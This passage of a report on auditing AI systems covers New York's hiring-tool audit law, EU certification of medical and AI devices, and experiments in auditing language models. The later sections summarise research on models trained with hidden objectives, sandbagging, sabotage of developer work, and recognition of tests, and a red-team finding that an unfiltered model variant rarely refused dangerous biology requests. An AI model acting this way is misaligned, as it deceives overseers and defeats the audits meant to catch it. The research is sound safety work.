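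The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits.) The 17 are only potential violations because nobody has fully investigated them. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could find an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

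The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

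The department's attitude may have changed since. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in 2026 with more money and staff. That November, the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advised companies to list their hiring tools now. It is unclear whether the department has yet fined anyone under Local Law 144. The audit rules have not become stricter. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

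Lawmakers elsewhere have been reluctant to copy the audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. The threat of federal enforcement behind the four-fifths guideline has also weakened. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. If agencies stop pursuing such cases, employers will have less reason to hide a low ratio, but also less reason to fix it.

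### An auditor who read the code

Before the city passed its law, Pymetrics, a New York hiring company, volunteered for a much deeper audit. The company had candidates play short computer games that measured traits such as attention and appetite for risk. It trained a model for each client on the game results of the client's successful employees, then looked for candidates who played similarly. It promised that every model would meet the four-fifths guideline before a client used it.

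Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University checked that promise in an audit, which Pymetrics passed, and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They read the source code and ran it on synthetic data to find out whether it tested models against the guideline correctly, whether the models used sex or race as inputs, and whether anyone could get around the tests by accident or on purpose. They also looked at the company's safeguards against human error and its assumptions about the data.

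Synthetic data was useful here because it tested the actual program. An auditor can build a data set in which a model clearly favours men and see whether the code rejects the model. A New York audit based on historical data can't do this. But Wilson's team examined a check that pymetrics ran before release, and a client's real applicants may differ from the people in that check. Only records of actual use would reveal such a difference, so the two kinds of audit would complement each other. Few New York auditors could do both. Those whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting even data from employers and vendors.

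Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The researchers kept the right to publish their findings, but four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft made the paper their main example of conflicts of interest and argued that the field neglects the people whom such systems affect. The audit did focus on questions that suited the company. It didn't examine whether people who play a game the way good employees do are likely to be good employees themselves, which is what a rejected candidate would most want to know. These problems don't make the findings about the code wrong, but readers have to trust the findings because they can't inspect the code.

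### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

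About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, in what the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants began to pollute less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the difference. But the experiment made all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks.

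As in the old Gujarat system, the audited company in New York chooses and pays its auditor, and the published results also fall mostly on the favorable side of a well-known threshold, in this case the four-fifths rule's ratio of 0.8. This resemblance is at best suggestive, because employers withholding bad reports would produce the same pattern even if the auditors were honest.

New York could fairly easily copy Gujarat's random assignment and central payment of auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 audit firms, and the city could charge employers a fixed fee and allocate the work. This would stop employers from shopping for an auditor who accepts random numbers as test data. It wouldn't reach employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them, whereas Gujarat's regulator knew which plants had to be audited. Honest audit results also might not change the software. Gujarat's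 plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them for exceeding a limit, and New York sets no comparable limit for hiring software.

Back-checks are harder to apply to hiring software. A second technician can take a fresh reading at the same chimney, but a second auditor with the same spreadsheet will get the same impact ratio. The distortions in New York arise earlier, in the choice of data, period, pool and cut-off, so a useful back-check would have to start from the vendor's own records of who applied and how each person scored.

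## European notified bodies: medical devices and the AI Act

In the European Union, the maker of a pacemaker or an X-ray program chooses and pays its own certifier, but must pick one that a national government has approved. New York requires only that the auditor of a hiring tool have no stake in it. The EU's approved certifiers are called notified bodies because governments notify the European Commission of their names. They have certified medical devices since the 1990s, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has them certify some AI systems as well. Their approval is legally required before the product can be sold, whereas TÜV Austria's scheme is voluntary.

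### Designation, supervision and pay

A firm that wants to certify medical devices applies to the responsible authority in its country. Three experts, normally one from the Commission and two from other member states, join the authority in assessing the firm. If the firm passes, the authority designates it for particular kinds of device. The authority then audits it on site at least once a year and can restrict or withdraw the designation.

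Manufacturers pay the fees, and each notified body has to publish its standard rates. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it has to disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. Notified bodies aren't allowed to advise their clients, although LNE and AIUC do. Assessors' pay can't depend on the results. Notified bodies still have the incentive to be lenient that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, because an unhappy client can move to another body later.

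### From application to certificate

Medical devices fall into four risk classes, which determine whether the maker must involve a notified body before affixing the CE mark, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal to revise the rules. Makers of most class I devices, such as simple bandages, declare conformity themselves. Makers of class IIa, IIb and III devices need a notified body.

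The notified body first audits the quality-management system, which covers how the company designs products, controls suppliers and handles complaints. It then reviews the technical file, which contains the intended use, the risk analysis, the test results and the clinical evidence. It reads this file for every class III device, but for most class IIb devices it may read one representative file from each group of similar products. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company signs a declaration of conformity.

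Auditors return every year. At least once every five years, they also come unannounced and test samples from production. TÜV NORD CERT (2025) requires its clients to report regularly when their sites will not be producing, which should prevent unannounced visits at those times. Certificates expire after five years. Taylor (2026) reported in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the Commission wants to replace the expiry date with periodic reviews scaled to the risk.

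### The PIP breast implants

European regulators began to insist on surprise visits after a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). PIP's design file listed an approved medical gel. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017).

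TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

A court in Frankenthal held in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) summarises the EU court's ruling of 16 February 2017 as saying that a notified body's role is to protect a device's end users, but that national courts decide whether those users can claim damages from the notified body.

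The EU court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. The rule is weak because an auditor who looks only at the client's prepared paperwork is unlikely to find such evidence. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that summer.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The commercial court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that it was, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

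A dishonest AI developer could do as PIP did and describe one data set in the technical file while training on another. The equivalent of PIP's invoices would be records not written for auditors, such as contracts with data suppliers and bills for labelling. Auditors need such records more here than they did at PIP, because a laboratory can analyse the gel in an implant, but methods for proving which data produced a model are still experimental. On a surprise visit to a software company, inspectors could at least check whether it ships the certified version, by comparing that version's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the file customers are downloading.

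### What notified bodies ask about machine learning

Germany's notified bodies (IG-NB) wrote a questionnaire on AI for their clients, and the European association Team-NB adopted a joint version, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, in November 2024. It isn't mandatory, but applicants can expect similar questions.

The maker has to justify where it collected its training, validation and test sets and why they represent the intended patients. Where appropriate, it should compare them with official statistics, scientific publications or patient registries. It also has to rule out label leakage, in which something in the input reveals the answer. For example, software might learn to recognise a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors have already inserted.

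The notified bodies ask how many people labelled the data, how the company trained them and checked their competence, and how it reviews the labels. They also ask how the company makes sure that labellers remain "capable and willing to perform" throughout. This matters because somebody who has looked at scans for six hours will make more mistakes than somebody who has just started.

To answer the question on test-set independence, the maker has to document how it ensures that no test data was also used for training or validation. Other questions cover performance on separate subgroups, the cases the model predicted worst, and whether users check the results or trust them blindly.

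Team-NB and IG-NB state that they set requirements for processes, not products. They ask applicants to justify the number of records but set no minimum number and no maximum error rate. Five of the eight questions on labelling cite no law or standard, so an applicant who disagrees with an assessor has little to cite in response. However, unlike LNE's process certificate, the device rules require clinical evidence about the product itself.

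Notified bodies don't currently consider devices that keep learning after sale "certifiable" unless the maker ensures that the device stays within its validated scope. Changes above a certain threshold need a new assessment before the changed device goes on the market.

The AI Act is less strict. Changes that the maker specified in advance and documented for the first assessment don't require a new one. For example, a maker might test the software across a range of alarm thresholds, including both limits, and let it adjust the threshold within that range. Notified bodies would probably accept that too, but they would not accept open-ended retraining.

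### ChestLink

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reads chest X-rays. When it is confident that an X-ray shows nothing that needs action, it writes the report without a radiologist looking at the image, according to its entry on beudamed, a site that lists medical devices. Radiologists read the rest. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announced the product's class IIb certification in March 2022 and called ChestLink the first approved imaging application to make diagnoses autonomously.

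Diagnostic software is normally class IIa, but it moves up to IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. One could argue for class III here, since a missed tumour can be fatal. Class III would have required the maker to publish a summary of the software's safety and clinical evidence, which class IIb doesn't require.

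The public therefore has mainly the company's own figures. The company told AuntMinnie that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites before certification, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors (*Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*). Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software passes on to a radiologist. If a tenth of the 500,000 X-rays were abnormal, 99% sensitivity would mean about 500 misses, and to report no clinically relevant errors, someone would have had to judge every miss harmless.

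A Finnish study followed a few months after certification. On 10,000 primary care X-rays from the city of Oulu, ChestLink reached 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity and missed no critical findings, according to Oxipit (2022). If 3,000 of the X-rays had been abnormal, the software would have wrongly cleared six of them, compared with 30 at 99% sensitivity. It would also have cleared 36.4% of the 7,000 normal ones, or about 2,550, sparing radiologists roughly a quarter of the work.

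The clean record on critical findings is more reassuring the more such findings the sample contained. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share missed is 1% if there were 300 and about 10% if there were 30. The beudamed entry also lists 32 countries, and patients elsewhere may differ from those in Oulu. Team-NB and IG-NB want makers to justify applying results from one population to another, but the justifications stay in the technical file.

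Even finding the right certificate can be confusing. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* reports that Oxipit first published its quality-management certificate as proof of the CE mark, when it should have published its declaration of conformity. Hardian Health later saw the declaration and found it correct, but considered "partial autonomy" a fairer description of the product.

Products based on language models have since received certificates too. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors, uses a language model to search validated medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. VDE (2025), whose health experts worked with the company, announced the chatbot's class IIb certificate in April 2025. The questions on data origin and labelling suit such products less well, because a company that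 builds on somebody else's language model usually can't say what data it was trained on. In these cases, Team-NB and IG-NB ask the manufacturer to show why the pretraining suits the task.

### Who needs a notified body under the AI Act

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These are regulated products, safety components of such products, or systems used for purposes in eight listed areas.

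| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Product, or safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment | ChestLink | The product's notified body, which adds the AI requirements to its usual checks |
| Biometrics | Finding a face in a crowd | The maker, if it has applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The seven other areas | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring | The maker |

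Biometrics here excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone. For some products, such as certain toys, existing law lets a maker who follows harmonised standards skip the outside assessment. The 2026 amendments preserve that option, but only if the maker also follows standards covering all the AI requirements.

A maker who assesses its own system checks its quality management against the Act and its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs the declaration and affixes the CE mark. A hiring tool sold in New York and Paris would therefore need an outside auditor only in New York, although the European rules cover far more than impact ratios.

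### Article 10 and harmonised standards

Article 10 of the AI Act requires makers to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed about it and which gaps remain. They must also look for and address biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

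Article 10 contains no numbers, so the maker of the digger camera couldn't tell from it whether a coverage rate of 75% was enough. The accuracy requirement is just as open, since it specifies only an "appropriate" level.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, and cites the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Makers may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way.

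This gives standards committees a lot of power over what the law means in practice. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for the development of AI standards to be more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The position in late 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reasons were that standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

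Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the relevant date, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same model. ChestLink could therefore stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules after August 2028, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

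EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard written for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert), making it the first harmonised standard under the Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The standard on risk management was still a draft open for comments in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

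BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that EN 18286 supports Article 17, which covers a provider's quality management. The standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity with Article 10, on data, or with the accuracy requirement. The most specific support for the law so far therefore covers a company's procedures rather than its data or system. Makers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they apply standards for the system requirements, so they will need a notified body until those standards exist.

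It is unclear how many bodies governments have designated under the AI Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing their designating authorities. As a stopgap, the omnibus lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI if their earlier designation covered certain requirements, including independence and competence. These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. The European Union describes the stopgap as an 18-month arrangement, which would end about six months before the rules for medical devices start to apply. If governments process the applications slowly, device makers could find fewer assessors when those rules take effect.

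Designations will also specify which technologies a body may assess. A body that wants to assess ChestLink will need one code for medical devices and another for systems that process images. Assessing Prof. Valmed would require the code for generative AI. Agentic AI falls under a catch-all code for emerging technologies. These codes should stop a body that knows only X-ray software from certifying a chatbot.

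The rules for medical devices may change again. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), AI devices that need a notified body remain high-risk under the AI Act for now, but a pending Commission proposal would make the medical device rules their main framework.

### Should makers assess themselves?

EU legislators let most makers in the listed areas assess themselves partly because certifiers' experience was in product safety. Someone who can inspect a ventilator may not know how to check whether an exam-marking program is fair to dyslexic pupils. Requiring outside assessment for every such program would also have created a long queue, and the fees and delays would have burdened small companies most. Makers know their own systems best, and they must still show authorities their documentation on request. Large companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,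 whichever is higher.

But authorities have to suspect a problem before they ask. A doctor who sees a patient's tumour grow may check the old X-ray and find that the software missed it, but a rejected job applicant or borrower rarely has any such evidence to check. This means self-assessment is the rule in the areas where mistakes are least likely to come to light. Makers can also conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. They have to record their reasons and register the system, which at least gives outsiders a list to start from, whereas employers in New York who decided that the law didn't cover them left no record.

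PIP complicates the case for outside assessors because it had one and deceived it. But the fraud supports better checks more than it supports having none, since a company willing to deceive its auditors would have been very unlikely to report itself. Because assessors are scarce, authorities could pick self-assessed systems at random and test them on data the maker has never seen, like the back-checks in Gujarat. A few dozen such tests a year would cost far less than certifying every system, and no maker would know in advance whether its system would be tested.

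## An experiment with a planted flaw: what access auditors need

After an ordinary audit, nobody can say how many faults the auditor missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They can also vary what the auditors see and measure how much this affects their ability to find the fault.

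### The 2025 audit

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the experiment that inspired most of the later ones (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then not to reveal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) classifies the objective as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of doing what the developers wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

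Three successes in four attempts are compatible with success rates from 19% to 99% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval). All four teams examined the same model, which had one flaw that researchers had planted, and an accidental flaw may be easier or harder to find. Repeating the game with people is difficult because nobody can play again after learning the answer and there are few expert auditors to recruit.

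### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditors' access into these main types:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Test sets, attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
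| White-box | All weights and internal activity, and permission to retrain the model | Stronger attacks, study of the internals, retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its source, choosing better tests |

White-box access includes the two types above it, while outside-the-box access is separate. FIDO's laboratories have black-box access, and LNE's auditors mostly have outside-the-box access. A New York auditor who receives a spreadsheet of past scores doesn't even have black-box access, because the auditor can't choose the inputs.

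### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

An AI agent can play the same auditing game hundreds of times, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the flawed model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which turn a network's internal activity into a form people can read. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to keep pursuing its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

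If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the answer, at least one would find it 75% of the time, but anyone pooling their reports would still have to pick the right one. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to finding the planted flaw. This supports giving auditors more than black-box access, though the experiment tested only one flaw in one model.

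*AuditBench* tests many more planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One copy gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations about AI safety. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

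The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a far weaker model than the best of late 2026. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This criterion is generous, because a certifier who received one correct suspicion and nine false ones would still have to do a lot of checking.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
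|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Internal activity shifted towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked only when a second model supplied a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

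White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five tools averaged a success rate of 46.9% on these models, against 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference on models that had the weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they did about four points worse than chat alone, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations. No tool of any type raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

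In this experiment, extra access sometimes led the agent to find less, although it can't reduce what an auditor is able to find. Models shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. In one case, an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the flaw (faking solutions to impossible coding problems), but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person or a stronger agent might have used the clue.

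The table offers some support for restricting auditors to black-box access, but only for a broader form of that access than most people have in mind. The successful tools need control over the format of the model's input, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. *AuditBench* also didn't let the agent search the training data, one of the two things that mattered most in Anthropic's game.

### Clearing the innocent

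A certifier also has to recognise a sound system. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine both outputs and internals. They missed one of the two flawed models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They therefore classified only one model correctly, whereas passing every model would have given three correct results.

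The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the flawed model they had missed but were still wrong about three of the five models. The experiment involved only one team of auditors, and the test was hard because the opposing team had built the models to mislead them. Still, it shows that white-box access doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict.

Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

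Working alone, the agent exposed only one saboteur. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but the averages and overall summary obscured them, much as a model can pass China's 90% test while failing every privacy question. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He concluded only that each innocent model was less than 50% likely to be a saboteur. That was enough to win the game, but few buyers would accept it as certification.

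An outside auditor might have struggled more. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues expected that, without similar tasks, it would be hard to tell them from innocent models. An auditor has to learn from the developer how its staff use a model before deciding what to test, which is a practical reason for outside-the-box access.

### Why outputs may not be enough

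Casper and colleagues had argued for deeper access before any of these games, partly because queries can reveal a failure but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. TÜV Austria's assumption that future inputs will resemble the sample is a poor fit for a chatbot whose users may be trying to break it.

White-box access makes it easier to search for failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows for every number in the input whether raising or lowering it slightly would bring the system closer to failing. For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, one calculation covers all 10,000 pixels. An auditor who sees only outputs would need about 10,000 queries to estimate the gradient, and would have to repeat them after each change to the picture. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts, and Casper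 and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

They also hope that an auditor could use a model's internals to show that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting to it. That would be better evidence than a thousand balanced answers. However, the classifier might simply be too weak, and a capable chatbot's internal activity will usually reflect what a user has just said, so the test would often be inconclusive.

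Their point about components has held up well. An auditor who sees only the finished product can't test the model separately from the filters around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from this autumn. OpenAI let the testers try several variants of its new model, including some without the filters that screen for dangerous biology. In one test, an early variant without those filters rarely refused the requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. If SecureBio had tested only the product, it would have seen a perfect score and missed the model's dependence on its filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on that test. SecureBio could find the problem without access to the weights because it was able to test the model with the filters off.

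*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as a minimum because outputs are what users get, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the auditor holds fewer secrets that could leak. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want to supplement black-box testing. The experiments so far support giving auditors flexible testing and training data more strongly than they support routinely giving them weights, although Taylor's auditors caught the model they had missed only after they could train it.

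### Secrecy and secure access

Developers have resisted deeper access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify performance than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about code, which reveals little about what a network has learned, but the objection doesn't apply to weights, training data or internal test results.

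The worry about leaks is more serious. Stolen weights would cost the developer its trade secrets and could give criminals a model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the risk:

- **Remote access.** Auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and get back the results, never the weights. They could first develop the analyses on a mock model. The developer would have to watch for combinations of results from which someone could reconstruct the weights.
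- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the developer's premises with full access to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, already examines nuclear facilities on site.
- **Legal duties.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. That is plausible, but auditors would add to the number of people with access, and one audit firm might work for several competitors. The secure room seems the best compromise for the few systems whose weights are worth stealing, while a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough for a hiring tool.

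Where the law gives auditors no right of access, the developer decides how much they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that outsiders often got only black-box access to the leading models, though the American and British government institutes had deeper access in some tests, as did the non-profits METR and Apollo Research in pilots. Also in January, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model. It suggested allowing more than 20 working days for such experiments. SecureBio had 15 working days for its simpler tests of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI released the model four days after the final report.

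### When models recognise tests

All probing assumes that a system behaves in a test as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker for language models. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had shown more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

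A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but even a partial difference could make the results misleading. By the rule of three, a model that fails once in 1,000 real uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random tests without a failure. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, that chance would rise to 74%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the auditor doesn't know what share the model recognises. PIP also knew when it was being checked, because TÜV Rheinland announced every visit.

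A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test recognition. Training data and development records don't change when a model recognises a test, so they become more valuable to auditors as models get better at recognising tests. Auditors still need a way to check that the records are genuine, such as a mature version of proof-of-training-data.

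## Auditors for the largest AI developers: Illinois, California and the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. In September California passed two laws about the auditors. Later that month leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising among other things to have outsiders check their safety controls. Parts of these measures resemble academic proposals from the previous ten years for an expert agency that would certify AI systems.

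### Agencies and licensed regulators

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, made one of the earliest proposals in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Congress would set up an agency of specialists to write safety rules and to certify AI systems using the results of tests run by their developers. A developer could sell a system without a certificate but would take on much more legal risk. Anyone injured by an uncertified system could claim damages however careful its maker had been (strict liability), while a certificate would mean that the injured person had to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

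Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist. If the robot has a certificate, the cyclist must show that the developer skipped a test that a careful developer would have run, and the evidence is probably in the developer's files. Without a certificate, the cyclist only has to show that the robot caused the injury. A developer that expects many such claims would have good reason to pay for testing. But if the agency certifies a dangerous system by mistake, the victims will find it harder to get compensation.

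Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would classify algorithms by complexity and danger, set standards, and require some developers to disclose information. The riskiest algorithms would need its approval before sale. The comparison with medicines is reasonable, because doctors use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands and rely on trials to show that they work. But a drug trial tests a fixed compound against a named disease, and a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of the disease.

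Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark doubted that governments had the expertise to keep up with AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that the state license private regulators and require AI companies to buy supervision from one of them. The state would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of reaching them. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.)

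Competition could also favour the most lenient regulator, so the state would have to measure outcomes and withdraw licences. That is feasible for driverless cars, which have enough accidents to count, but hardly for catastrophes. If a regulator's clients cause no catastrophes in ten years, the rule of three shows only that their rate is below about three per decade.

### Illinois: an annual audit

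Illinois adopted the compulsory purchase from this last proposal but not the licensing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and that Illinois added an audit requirement. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later.

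The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed. The bill covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power may therefore not be covered.

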